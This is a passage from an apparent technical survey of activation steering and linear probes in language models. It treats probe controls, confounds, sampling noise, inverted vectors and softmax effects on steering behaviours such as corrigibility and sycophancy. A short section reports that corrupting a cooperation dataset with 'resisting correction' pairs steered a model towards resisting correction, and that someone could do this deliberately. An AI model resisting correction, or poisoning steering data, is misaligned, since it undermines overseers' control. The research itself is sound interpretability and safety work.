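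Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, used both controls to study whether Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, represents reasoning tasks differently from factual recall. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a first comparison of mathematics problems with trivia questions, the length of the prompt alone reached 0.994. Nabi then drew 400 examples from four datasets so that the two groups had similar lengths:

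| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on random labels | 0.48 |
| Prompt length | 0.66 |
| Word frequencies | 0.99 |
| Difference-in-means direction, best layer | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression on all 1,024 dimensions, best layer | 1.00 |

Word frequencies, which come from the text alone, predict the labels nearly as well as the probe does, so the direction may represent the vocabulary of mathematics problems rather than anything about reasoning. The random-label control can't detect this, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to vocabulary. The tie in the last two rows shows that the simpler method of finding a direction was good enough. It doesn't show that the other 1,023 dimensions add nothing, as Nabi suggests, because logistic regression also scores each example by a single dot product. A non-linear probe would have been a better test of whether a single direction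 misses any information.

Permutation can also serve as a statistical test. Lee and colleagues describe a study that shuffled which attributes, such as age or occupation, belonged to which vectors, and found that the true pairing gave a better linear fit than the shuffled ones. As they note, such a result rejects one account of what vectors would look like without linear structure, but it doesn't establish that linear structure is the right description.

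### Why perpendicular directions are weak evidence

The nearly perpendicular concept directions that Park and colleagues found are weak evidence, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular too. A short calculation shows how nearly. Take two independent random vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, and rotate the space until $u$ lies along the first axis. Their dot product is then the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of all $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so

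$$\mathbb{E}[u \cdot v] = 0, \qquad \text{Var}(u \cdot v) = \frac{1}{n}$$

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so about 95% of random pairs meet at angles between 88 and 92 degrees. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* therefore argues against treating right angles as meaningful. In an experiment in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, random vectors from an untrained model showed the same perpendicular pattern as trained ones after the rescaling that makes the token vectors' covariance uniform.

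Even a comparison with random vectors can mislead. In their follow-up on hierarchies, Park et al. found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" was nearly perpendicular to "animal" itself. Replacing the animal vector with a random vector $r$ destroys this pattern, but Lee and colleagues conclude that the contrast is largely trivial. The dot product $(v_{\text{mammal}} - r) \cdot r$ equals $v_{\text{mammal}} \cdot r - \|r\|^2$. The first term is close to zero, as for any random vector, which leaves $-\|r\|^2$, and that is never zero.

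A large cosine similarity is more informative, because it rarely arises by chance. In the Othello model, Nanda and colleagues compared the probe's direction for "empty" with the output of the first attention heads when a square has been played. The average similarity was −0.862, whereas the standard deviation for random pairs in 512 dimensions is 0.044. That figure somewhat understates chance similarity in real models, whose activations are concentrated in some directions, but not by nearly enough to explain this result.

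Nabi also compared the difference-in-means direction for reasoning against recall before and after reinforcement learning. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, which is far above chance in 1,024 dimensions but far below 1. Newly trained probes still reached an AUROC of 1.00, so the information remained but its direction had changed. A steering vector computed before further training may no longer be the right one to add afterwards.

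### Interventions

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the Othello model uses its internal representation of the board by adding probe directions to the activations at every layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they moved the activation towards "mine" for that square. They then compared the moves legal on the altered board with the same number of the model's top predictions, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Without an intervention, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors over 1,000 positions. Adding the probe directions reduced this to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 achieved by an earlier method that adjusted activations in several steps with a non-linear probe.

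This result supports both parts of the definition, because the board is linearly readable and changing its representation changes the moves accordingly. However, late in the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the model doesn't always compute the whole board before finding the moves.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran a similar test on the choice of output language, using seven models and about 1.32 million generated texts. At each layer, Srivastav computed the main directions of variation across sentences from United Nations documents and kept the one that best separated two languages. Srivastav then tested steering along that direction on a different set of sentences.

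A long enough vector in any direction might disrupt a model and change its language as a side effect, so Srivastav also added random vectors of equal length. Disruption alone can't explain the changes, because the random vectors had much less effect. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English towards Chinese at layer 18 produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for the random vector. Steering from Chinese towards English reduced that share to 0.1%, while the random vector left it at 86.6%.

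Removing a direction is a different test from adding to it. Srivastav set the projection onto the language axis to its average value while the model was writing Chinese. Doing this in early and middle layers changed little, but at layer 24, the last layer, it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%. Srivastav interprets this as a return to English by default and doesn't conclude that the axis is the model's only representation of language.

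English was the easier target in steering, too. In all eight comparisons involving English, a larger share of settings succeeded when steering towards it than away from it. In Qwen 3.5-9B, the shares were 82.5% and 6.6%. Equal steps in opposite directions therefore may not have equal effects.

Successfully changing the output language also did not guarantee usable text. On 200 science questions, Qwen 3.5-2B answered 92.0% correctly without steering. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese on 98.0% of them and reduced accuracy to 80.5%, mostly because some responses had no properly formatted answer. Strong steering produced Chinese every time, so it would have scored higher than moderate steering on language alone, but it produced no valid answers.

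### Detecting a concept and producing it

The Othello and language studies found directions that worked for both reading and writing. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this more broadly by comparing detection and steering on 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder entries. It used two layers each of Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples. Another language model wrote the responses containing the concept, and the Gemma model itself wrote the ordinary ones. The detection test set also included near misses, such as texts that use a related word in another sense.

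For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single zero rating makes the score zero. If a steering vector makes the model write about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignore the question, the response scores zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths per concept, picked the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

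| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference-in-means vectors and linear probes detect concepts about equally well, but difference-in-means vectors steer more than twice as well, which agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found for truth. The two sparse-autoencoder rows show even more clearly that better detection need not improve steering. Choosing the entry that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got very slightly worse.

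ReFT-r1 shows that a single vector can detect a concept well and steer reasonably well if it is trained for both, though plain prompting still did better. The low scores for sparse autoencoders should be read cautiously because the descriptions were generated automatically, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions are partly to blame. The detection scores should also be read cautiously, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The steering score combines three ratings, so a low value can mean that the concept was missing or that the vector damaged the text. Larger strengths lowered the instruction rating for every method.

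Adding a direction that detects a concept well can suppress that concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such directions in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, among difference-in-means vectors they computed for the outputs of single attention heads. They tested three models and covered corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B detected the concept with an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the steering strength rose. The highest score with the vector subtracted was 0.5 above the lowest score with it added.

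For example, suppose the model's tendency to express a concept is $a - 3b$. In texts with the concept, $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, and in other texts both are zero, so the tendency is 1 with the concept and 0 without it. The value of $b$ then identifies the concept perfectly. But adding 1 to $b$ alone lowers the tendency by 3, because $a$ doesn't rise with it. Since $a$ and $b$ always change together in natural text, probing that text can't reveal which one promotes the concept.

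Torop and colleagues looked for traces of the inversion in later attention heads that also detect the concept. The projections onto the concept directions in those heads tended to rise after an ordinary steering vector was added and to fall, as if the concept were absent, after an inverted one. The sign of the average change correctly classified 82% of 90 selected vectors as ordinary or inverted, without the model generating any text. Torop and colleagues treat this as a symptom of the inversion and don't claim to have explained it.

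They then applied this check to an existing method that steers many heads at once, chosen for how well they detect the concept. Reversing the vectors that the check marked as inverted improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The original method had apparently been pushing some heads the wrong way. It is harder to say how often vectors are inverted, because Torop and colleagues deliberately searched for strong cases, three for each combination of model and concept. An inverted vector has the wrong effect on average, so reversing its sign can fix it. Anti-steerable examples, by contrast, are individual inputs that respond in the wrong direction to a vector that works on most others.

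### What successful steering proves

A random vector of equal length is an easy control to beat because, in a large space, it barely overlaps with anything the model uses. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used a harder test. They gave a model ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version, they made the task unrecognisable by shuffling the answers, so that "dog" might go with "gato". To restore the task, they averaged the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts and added the resulting steering vector to the last token of the shuffled prompts.

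The vector was effective but very large. In Llama, it was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. In Qwen, where the task was turning verbs into the past tense, it was 77 times as long. Shih and colleagues measured each edit by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. A score of 1 means the edit produced the same gain as copying the last token's activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

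| Edit at the chosen layer | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | −0.015 | 0.014 |
| Steering vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Steering vector, full length | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Three other structured directions, full length | between −0.316 and 0.085, with the random one | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random direction, full length | between −0.316 and 0.085, with the structured ones | 0.175 |

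The three structured directions were the difference between the correct and shuffled activations for the same prompt, an average of that difference over other prompts, and the steering vector for another task. In Llama, none of them worked nearly as well as the vector made for the task, so that vector's direction mattered as well as its length. In Qwen, all three worked at least as well. A researcher who compared Qwen's vector only with the random one (0.544 against 0.175) might have concluded that it was specific to the past tense.

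Successful steering therefore shows that adding a particular vector at a particular place and strength changes the output. If other vectors of the same length fail, it also shows that the direction matters. Neither result shows that the model uses that vector to represent the concept without steering. In both models that Shih and colleagues tested, an edit of natural size did almost nothing, and neither did inserting the activation that the model itself produces on the correct prompt. However, they tested only one task and one layer per model and edited only the last token, so the model may hold the task information at other positions or spread it over several layers.

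Stronger evidence is possible when the correct next step is known. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the internal representation of a written state, without changing the visible text, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same number of dimensions. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit merely favoured one answer.

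On the first version of this task, an ordinary steering vector also produced the intended next state in 64% of cases. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace that Shih and colleagues edited, so it produced a similar result mostly by changing other parts of the activation.

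## Weakly represented concepts and spurious correlations

A difference-in-means vector contains everything that differs on average between the positive and negative examples. If the corrigible answers in a dataset also happen to be more polite, the vector will contain politeness too. This accidental difference is a confound, and the harm it does depends largely on how strongly the model represents the intended concept.

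### The parts of a difference-in-means vector

Let $u$ be the true concept direction and $w$ a perpendicular direction for one confound, both of length 1. On average, the positive examples lie further along $u$ than the negative ones by an amount $g$, the concept gap, and further along $w$ by an amount $k$, the confound gap. The vector that a researcher computes is then

$$v = g\,u + k\,w + \varepsilon$$

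where $\varepsilon$ is sampling noise, the error that comes from estimating two averages from a limited number of examples. In a large space the noise is nearly perpendicular to both directions, so the cosine similarity between the computed vector and the true direction is roughly

$$\cos(v, u) \approx \frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2 + k^2 + \|\varepsilon\|^2}}$$

If we ignore noise for now, a concept gap of 0.5 and a confound gap of 2 give a cosine of $0.5/\sqrt{4.25}$, or 0.24, so the vector points 76 degrees away from the concept. Each increase of 1 in the steering strength $\alpha$ moves the activation by 0.5 along the concept and by 2 along the confound, four times as far. If the model represents the concept more strongly, with a gap of 5, the same confound changes the vector's direction much less. The cosine is then 0.93, and the activation moves only 0.4 times as far along the confound as along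 the concept.

Neither increasing $\alpha$ nor rescaling the vector to length 1 changes these ratios, but increasing $\alpha$ moves the activation further along the confound. Suppose the text becomes incoherent once the activation has moved more than 6 units along $w$. Both vectors reach this limit at $\alpha = 3$, where the first has moved the activation 1.5 units along the concept and the second has moved it 15. The response curve for the weak concept could therefore rise slightly and then collapse, even if the model's behaviour changed in exact proportion to any movement along $u$.

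The example treats the confound as perpendicular to the concept, whereas real concepts often overlap, which creates a separate problem.

### Sampling noise

Suppose there are $n$ positive and $n$ negative examples, and each of the $d$ coordinates varies between examples with standard deviation $s$. Each average then has a variance of $s^2/n$ per coordinate. The difference between the two averages has twice that, and adding up the coordinates gives

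$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2 = \frac{2\,d\,s^2}{n}$$

The length of the noise grows with the square root of the dimension and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 4,096 dimensions, $s = 0.1$ and 100 examples of each kind, it is about 0.9. A concept with a gap of 0.5 and no confound would yield a vector whose cosine with the concept's true direction is 0.48. The cosine rises to 0.87 with 1,000 examples of each kind, or to 0.98 with 100 of each if the gap is 5.

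More data does not remove a confound. With the confound gap of 2 included, the weak concept's cosine is 0.22 with 100 examples and about 0.24 with any larger number.

The formula exaggerates the noise in practice. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their total variance should replace $d\,s^2$. Using pairs that differ only in the answer also reduces the noise, because whatever the two versions share cancels out.

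Braun measured how many examples steering vectors need to stabilise in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples and compared it with vectors from random subsets of those pairs. With 100 pairs, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 for most behaviours, and with 150 it was above 0.95, though the overlap between the subsets and the full set somewhat inflates these similarities. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while repeated samples of 200 to 500 gave vectors with similarities above 0.99. Many of these precisely estimated vectors still steered badly, so noise does not seem to be the main obstacle at ordinary sample sizes.

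### Rare concepts in the training data

A concept gap may be small because the concept was rare in the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this idea on factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. They checked whether a single linear map, a matrix plus an offset, could produce the answer "Paris" from the activation for a subject such as "France". They then used the map in reverse to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer, and they called the share of edits that worked the "causality" score.

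Merullo and colleagues studied models with public training data, so they could count how often the subjects and objects of each relation appeared together. Linear maps worked consistently once this count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. The correlation between frequency and the causality score was 0.82. Lee and colleagues mention the relation between a company and its chief executive as one of the rarer relations for which no good linear map was found.

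"Causality" here means that changing the activation changes the answer, which the edits establish. The edits don't establish that frequency causes linear representation, because Merullo and colleagues never changed the training data. Frequent relations might also be simpler, or writers might express them in more uniform ways. A causal test would train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often the pairs occur.

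*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect frequency to matter. In the simplest case, where the relevant directions are perpendicular, training favours a direction according to how common it is in the data multiplied by how useful it is for predicting the next token. A rare but very informative concept could be favoured as much as a common one that hardly helps prediction, so frequency alone would not predict how strongly training favours a concept. Outside this case, the rule applies to a whole subspace and makes no prediction about any single named concept. In both synthetic settings and pretrained language models, the directions that the theory picks out were also the most linearly readable.

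None of this work measures how often corrigibility or sycophancy appears in training text. Rarity may give such behaviours weak steering vectors, but the evidence from capitals and chief executives doesn't show that it does.

### Absent, faint or non-linear

When a linear probe does badly, the model may not represent the concept, or may represent it only weakly or nonlinearly. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong concept, as happened when researchers probed the Othello model for black and white discs.

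If the model does not represent the concept, $g$ is zero and the steering vector consists of confounds and noise, however good the dataset is. If the model represents it weakly, better-matched examples can help because they reduce $k$ without changing $g$.

The difference in means can miss a non-linear concept entirely, even when the activations determine it perfectly. On the earlier plot of Othello discs by ownership and turn, each colour occupied two opposite corners of a square. If all four corners are equally common, both colours have their average at the centre, so the difference in means is exactly zero. A steering vector computed this way from a finite sample would contain only confounds and noise.

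When a linear probe performs poorly, a non-linear probe or the model's own answers can help narrow down the cause by showing that the information is there. In the study by Merullo and colleagues, the model correctly answered 84% of questions about the relation between stars and their constellations, but only 44% of the edits through the linear map worked. The model clearly had the information, but the linear map captured only part of how the model used it. Lee and colleagues label the rare relations "representation not found" instead of non-linear, which is safer because a failed linear map can't show which of the possible explanations is true.

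An accurate probe doesn't rule out a weakly represented concept, either. Suppose the concept gap is 0.5 and activations within each group vary by only 0.05 along $u$. A probe could then classify every example correctly, because its accuracy depends on the size of the concept gap relative to the spread within each group. But a confound gap of 2 would still leave the difference-in-means vector with a cosine of only 0.24 with $u$, because the quality of that vector depends on how large the concept gap is relative to the other gaps.

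### When steering backfires on individual inputs

Averages over a dataset can hide anti-steerable examples, where steering towards a behaviour makes the model favour it less. Tan and colleagues looked for them in 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of which test for one trait or behaviour. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer showing the behaviour, plotted the difference against steering strength and fitted a straight line. They call the line's slope the steerability, which is negative for anti-steerable examples.

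In several datasets, nearly half of the inputs were anti-steerable. In some of these, such as the dataset on preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones, the slopes formed two clusters. A positive average effect in such a dataset describes few of its inputs.

The format of the answers explained part of the variation between inputs. The models were often easier to steer towards a behaviour when the answer showing it was "Yes" than when it was "No". The letter of that answer also mattered, but the effect differed between datasets. Steering towards corrigibility worked better when the corrigible answer was "B", while "A" worked better for a dataset on self-awareness. These two factors accounted for much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

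A confound could produce this pattern, as the earlier numbers illustrate. Suppose a steering vector raises the logit difference by 0.5 through the concept and also favours the letter "A" by 2. The total effect is +2.5 on questions where "A" shows the behaviour and −1.5 on questions where "B" does. If the letters are evenly assigned, half of the inputs are anti-steerable and the slopes form two clusters, although the average effect is still +0.5. If the concept contributes 5 instead of 0.5, the effects are +7 and +3, and no input is anti-steerable.

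However, Tan and colleagues balanced the letters and the "Yes" and "No" answers in their training examples. This should have cancelled any average preference for one of them, so a leftover letter component is not an obvious explanation for the bias. They conclude that balancing the data can't remove it. Later layers might instead turn the same added vector into a larger change for one letter than for the other, which a description of $v$ alone can't capture.

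Datasets that steered well in Llama also tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Both models received the same examples of each behaviour, so the correlation cannot separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the behaviour itself. For the behaviours that could not be steered at all, Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may be too small or of poor quality, that the behaviours may not have linear representations, or that one label may cover several behaviours that the model treats separately.

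They also took vectors extracted from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts that told the model to show more or less of the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average. They tended to transfer worse the more the new prompt changed the model's unsteered answers. This is a problem for steering a model towards something it would not normally do.

### Predicting which behaviours will steer

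Braun and colleagues tried to predict steering failures from the training activations. They computed vectors from 250 pairs for each of 36 behaviours and tested them on 500 questions at $\alpha = 1$, again in Llama 2 7B Chat. About a third of all test questions were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Two measurements predicted which behaviours would steer well. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences of the individual pairs. The second is how well the positive and negative examples separate when projected onto the steering vector:

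$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections in each group. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, then $d' = 4$ and the groups barely overlap. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Behaviours with higher agreement and separation had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable examples.

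In his thesis, Braun also compared the lengths of the individual differences and the steering vectors. The individual differences were about as long for behaviours that steered badly as for those that steered well, but the steering vectors were shorter for behaviours that steered badly, because differences that point in various directions cancel when averaged. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. These ratios are not fully independent evidence. If all differences have the same length $L$, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector $v$ is exactly $\|v\|/L$, so ratios of 2 and 4 are equivalent to average similarities of 0.5 and 0.25.

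High agreement means that the pairs differ in a consistent way, but a confound that appears in every pair can also produce it. Braun's comparison of seven types of training prompt suggests that this happens. Some types added an instruction or five worked examples, which encouraged the behaviour in the positive prompts and discouraged it in the negative ones. When the prompts contained this added text but no answer, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the full-data vector for most behaviours. Yet these vectors did not steer clearly better than the others, probably because the consistent difference between positive and negative prompts came partly from the instruction itself.

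The seven prompt types also gave different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. If two vectors each have a cosine of $c$ with the true direction and otherwise have nothing in common, their similarity to each other is $c^2$. A similarity of 0.07 would then mean that $c$ is about 0.26, close to the 0.24 of the weak concept in the opening example. The low similarity could also arise because a behaviour has several directions that work equally well.

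Braun concludes that steering is unreliable because a single direction is too simple for many behaviours, and notes that no prompt type fixed the problem. The results are consistent with this explanation, but also with concepts that are weakly represented and mixed with inconsistent spurious correlations. A logistic regression classifier separated the positive and negative examples almost completely, even for behaviours that steered badly, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right. Braun tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations used to train it, and a classifier with 4,096 weights would be expected to separate so few examples almost perfectly.

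The predictors are based on results from one model, at one steering strength, on multiple-choice questions. A later study of 50 behaviours did not find that separation predicted how well steering worked.

### Centring and denoising

Several methods try to improve the vector without better examples. The simplest is centring, which subtracts the average activation on ordinary text from the average on the positive examples. It helps when there is no natural negative set, as with the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues. Suppose all activations share an offset of 100 units in some direction, and the positive examples add 0.5 along the concept and 2 along a confound. Their plain average has a cosine of about 0.005 with the concept. Subtracting the offset raises it to 0.24, but the confound still dominates. Centring does not change a vector that is already a difference in means, because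 subtracting the same average $m$ from both groups leaves $(\mu_+ - m) - (\mu_- - m) = \mu_+ - \mu_-$.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use a sparse autoencoder to decide which parts of the difference to keep. They give each entry a score, which is high if its average differs a lot between the positive and negative examples and varies little within each group. They multiply the highest-scoring entries by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, rebuild the activations and compute the steering vector from those. Since the rebuilding step is linear, for difference-in-means vectors this amounts to

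$$v_{\text{new}} = v + (m - 1) \sum_{j \in \text{top}} \Delta a_j \, W_j$$

where $\Delta a_j$ is the average difference in entry $j$ and $W_j$ is its direction. The method therefore gives extra weight to the part of $v$ that lies in the selected entries.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts with 50 prompts each. They counted how many more responses showed the concept with steering than without, as a percentage of prompts. For difference-in-means vectors, denoising raised this figure from 18% to 24% for sycophancy, from 28% to 30% for corrigibility and from 20% to 36% for political speech. The gains over all six concepts ranged from 2 percentage points, which is a single prompt, to 16. They also tried up to 35 combinations of $m$ and the number of selected entries, so some of the improvement may come from having more settings to choose from.

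As a check, they amplified the entries that the method had not selected. This generally made steering worse, as expected if those entries are mostly noise, although in some cases it made no difference. The result supports the idea that noise matters. However, the method does not protect against confounds. If all the sycophantic examples are also polite, an entry for politeness scores as high as one for sycophancy, and the method amplifies both.

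### Corrupted examples

Researchers often generate training examples automatically, so some will be wrong. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs for six behaviours in three models. Steering mostly still worked when 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted, though the effect depended heavily on the type of corruption.

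Mislabelled pairs contribute the clean vector with its sign reversed. With a fraction $p$ of them, the result is

$$v = (1-p)\,v_{\text{clean}} - p\,v_{\text{clean}} = (1 - 2p)\,v_{\text{clean}}$$

At 20% mislabelling, the vector keeps 60% of its length, and at 40% it keeps only 20%, but on average its direction stays the same. A larger $\alpha$ can make up for the lost length. Replacing pairs with random characters shrinks the vector less, to $(1-p)\,v_{\text{clean}}$, because the replacements contribute roughly nothing. Consistent with this, Anderson and colleagues found that both kinds of corruption left the direction almost unchanged and that mislabelling shortened the vector much more.

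Examples of a different behaviour are worse because they change the vector's direction. In one experiment, Anderson and colleagues mixed pairs for resisting correction into a dataset on cooperating with other AI systems. The clean vectors for these two behaviours have a cosine similarity of −0.67. If the two vectors are equally long, replacing 30% of the cooperation pairs produces a vector with 55% of the original length and a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the intended vector. The corruption weakened steering towards cooperation and pushed the model towards resisting correction, and someone could cause this effect deliberately.

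A robust average can undo much of this damage. The best method tested, which Lee and Valiant published in 2022, uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data and gives less weight to points far outside it. Except at the highest levels of corruption, it made steering nearly as effective as it was with clean data. Most other robust methods failed. This one gave inconsistent results when the unwanted behaviour resembled the intended one, because their activations then overlap.

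These results don't carry over easily to weak concepts. Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours that steered well with clean data. When mislabelling shrinks a concept gap that is already small, sampling noise stays the same size and makes up more of the vector. A robust average also can't help with a confound that most examples share, because those examples form the centre of the data.

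### Using several contexts to expose a confound

If a confound is present in one context and absent or reversed in another, comparing contexts can reveal it. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, turned this idea into a method called Context-Aided Representation Extraction, or CARE. It needs two labels per example, one for the concept and one for the context. CARE learns a shared vector $w_0$ for all contexts and a perpendicular correction $w_z$ for each context $z$, with both scaled to length 1, and predicts the concept from their sum:

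$$P(\text{concept} \mid h, z) = \sigma\big(w_0 \cdot h + w_z \cdot h + b\big)$$

A second term in the training objective trains each correction to predict the concept by itself, so that it doesn't become useless. An optional third term penalises a shared vector that works better in some contexts than others. After training, a researcher can use the shared vector alone, or add the correction if the context is known.

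One test concerned whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In training, 95% of the singular subjects came in simple phrases such as "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural ones in phrases with a relative clause. The test data kept this link, removed it or reversed it. Karlekar and colleagues also used each vector to make the model switch between singular and plural verbs. They report the likelihood of the original verb form relative to the opposite one, so lower is better and a value below 1 means that the model now prefers the opposite form. In layer 10 of GPT-2, the results were:

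| Link between number and phrase type in the test data | Difference in means: accuracy / steering | CARE, shared vector | CARE, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93.3% / 1.68 | 99.4% / 7.00 | 99.7% / 1.90 |
| None | 50.0% / 0.72 | 90.9% / 8.91 | 92.0% / 2.22 |
| Reversed | 6.0% / 0.31 | 84.5% / 11.2 | 85.9% / 3.71 |

A probe that recognised only the type of phrase would have scored 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference-in-means vector had therefore captured almost nothing except the confound, which could not be seen from its 93.3% accuracy on data like the training set. CARE recovered most of the lost accuracy.

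The ranking reversed for steering. The difference-in-means vector changed the verb more effectively than either version of CARE in all three conditions, even where it misclassified the number 94% of the time. Karlekar and colleagues argue that a good steering score alone doesn't make a direction a useful representation of the concept. This is a reasonable standard for understanding the model, but less so for only changing the verb. The pattern also depends on the model, since in Ministral 3B the shared CARE vector steered better than the difference in means in every condition.

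Across 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data, one of the two CARE versions was the best probe in 28 and the best steering method in 19. Difference in means steered best in the other 11. The tasks also included refusal and toxicity. This count favours CARE because the comparison included two versions of it and only one of difference in means. On a new dataset, CARE's shared vector for Gemma 2B identified harmful requests with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for difference in means, and it also steered slightly better.

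CARE can only deal with confounds that someone has labelled and that vary within the training data. It would miss a style shared by all the positive examples because one language model wrote them. A simpler remedy for labelled contexts, which the main comparison leaves out, is to compute the difference in means separately for simple phrases and for relative clauses, then average the two vectors. The phrase type is constant within each group, so a confound that adds the same amount to singular and plural examples cancels. However, only 5% of each kind of subject appears in the unusual phrase type, so the averages for those examples would be noisy.

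## Why outputs respond unevenly even to a correct direction

Even a steering vector free of confounds and noise would not change outputs in proportion to its strength, because of the model's softmax and normalization layers. The softmax makes all token probabilities sum to 1, so how much one token gains depends on how much the others gain. Normalization layers rescale every activation to a standard size, so each further unit of the vector eventually has less effect than the one before.

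### Competition between tokens

Consider a vector added after the last rescaling, so that only the softmax can bend the response. Let $b_i$ be token $i$'s logit without steering and $m_i$ its slope, the amount by which the vector raises that logit for each unit of $\alpha$. The token's probability is

$$p_i(\alpha) = \frac{e^{\,b_i + \alpha m_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,b_j + \alpha m_j}}$$

Taking the logarithm gives $\log p_i = b_i + \alpha m_i - \log \sum_j e^{\,b_j + \alpha m_j}$. The derivative of the last term is $\sum_j p_j m_j$, the average slope $\bar m$ when each token counts in proportion to its current probability. Therefore

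$$\frac{dp_i}{d\alpha} = p_i \,(m_i - \bar m)$$

A token gains probability only while its slope is above the current average. A positive slope isn't enough.

For example, suppose a vector for heat acts on three tokens, "warm", "hot" and "the". Their starting logits are 0, −2 and 3, and their slopes are 1, 2 and 0.

| $\alpha$ | "warm" | "hot" | "the" | "warm" or "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 0.6% | 94.6% | 5% |
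| 1 | 11.4% | 4.2% | 84.4% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 23.3% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 62% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 84.4% | 4.2% | 96% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 98.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At first nearly all the probability is on "the", so the average slope is only 0.06 and "warm" gains probability. As "hot" becomes more likely, the average rises, reaching 1, the slope of "warm", at $\alpha = 2.5$. Beyond that point "warm" loses probability. The direction is still correct, since each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies the odds of "warm" over "the" by $e$, which matches the proof by Park and colleagues that a correct vector changes log-odds linearly. A researcher who tracked only "warm" would conclude that steering backfires above 2.5, even though the combined probability of "warm" and "hot" keeps rising.

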